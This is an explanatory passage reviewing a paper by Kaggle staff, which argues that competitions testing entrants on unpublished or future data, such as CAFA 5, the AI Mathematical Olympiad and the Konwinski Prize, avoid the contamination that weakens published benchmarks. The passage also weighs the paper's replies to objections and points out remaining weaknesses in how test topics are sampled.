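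Three competitions found different ways to test entrants on problems with no published answers. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, mathematicians wrote new problems. The Konwinski Prize organisers froze the submitted programs for three months, then tested them on software bugs reported during that time.

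Current and former Kaggle staff wrote the paper and have an interest in its conclusion, but they do consider objections. One is that researchers already publish new benchmarks almost daily. They reply that each of these loses its value once published, whereas a contest tests everyone before then. Another is that Chatbot Arena already supplies fresh questions, but they argue that an anonymous crowd can't replace tests written by experts. They also reject the view that only performance in real use matters, because the field would then lose shared evidence about why models succeed or fail.

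Another objection is that deadlines shut out good ideas that come later. The paper argues that combining the submissions to a Kaggle contest rarely beats the best single submission, so contests extract nearly everything that can be learned from the data. This argument is weak because combining existing submissions can't show how well an untried approach would have done.

Entrants can still exploit the mix of topics when the test items are too new to have been memorised. In a contest like CAFA 5, the test set depends on which proteins laboratories study in the following months, and a team that predicts this well could favour the functions those laboratories tend to find. New bug reports have the same weakness if they come from the same few projects as the old ones. Organisers still need to choose the sources, weight the topics and report a score for each topic.
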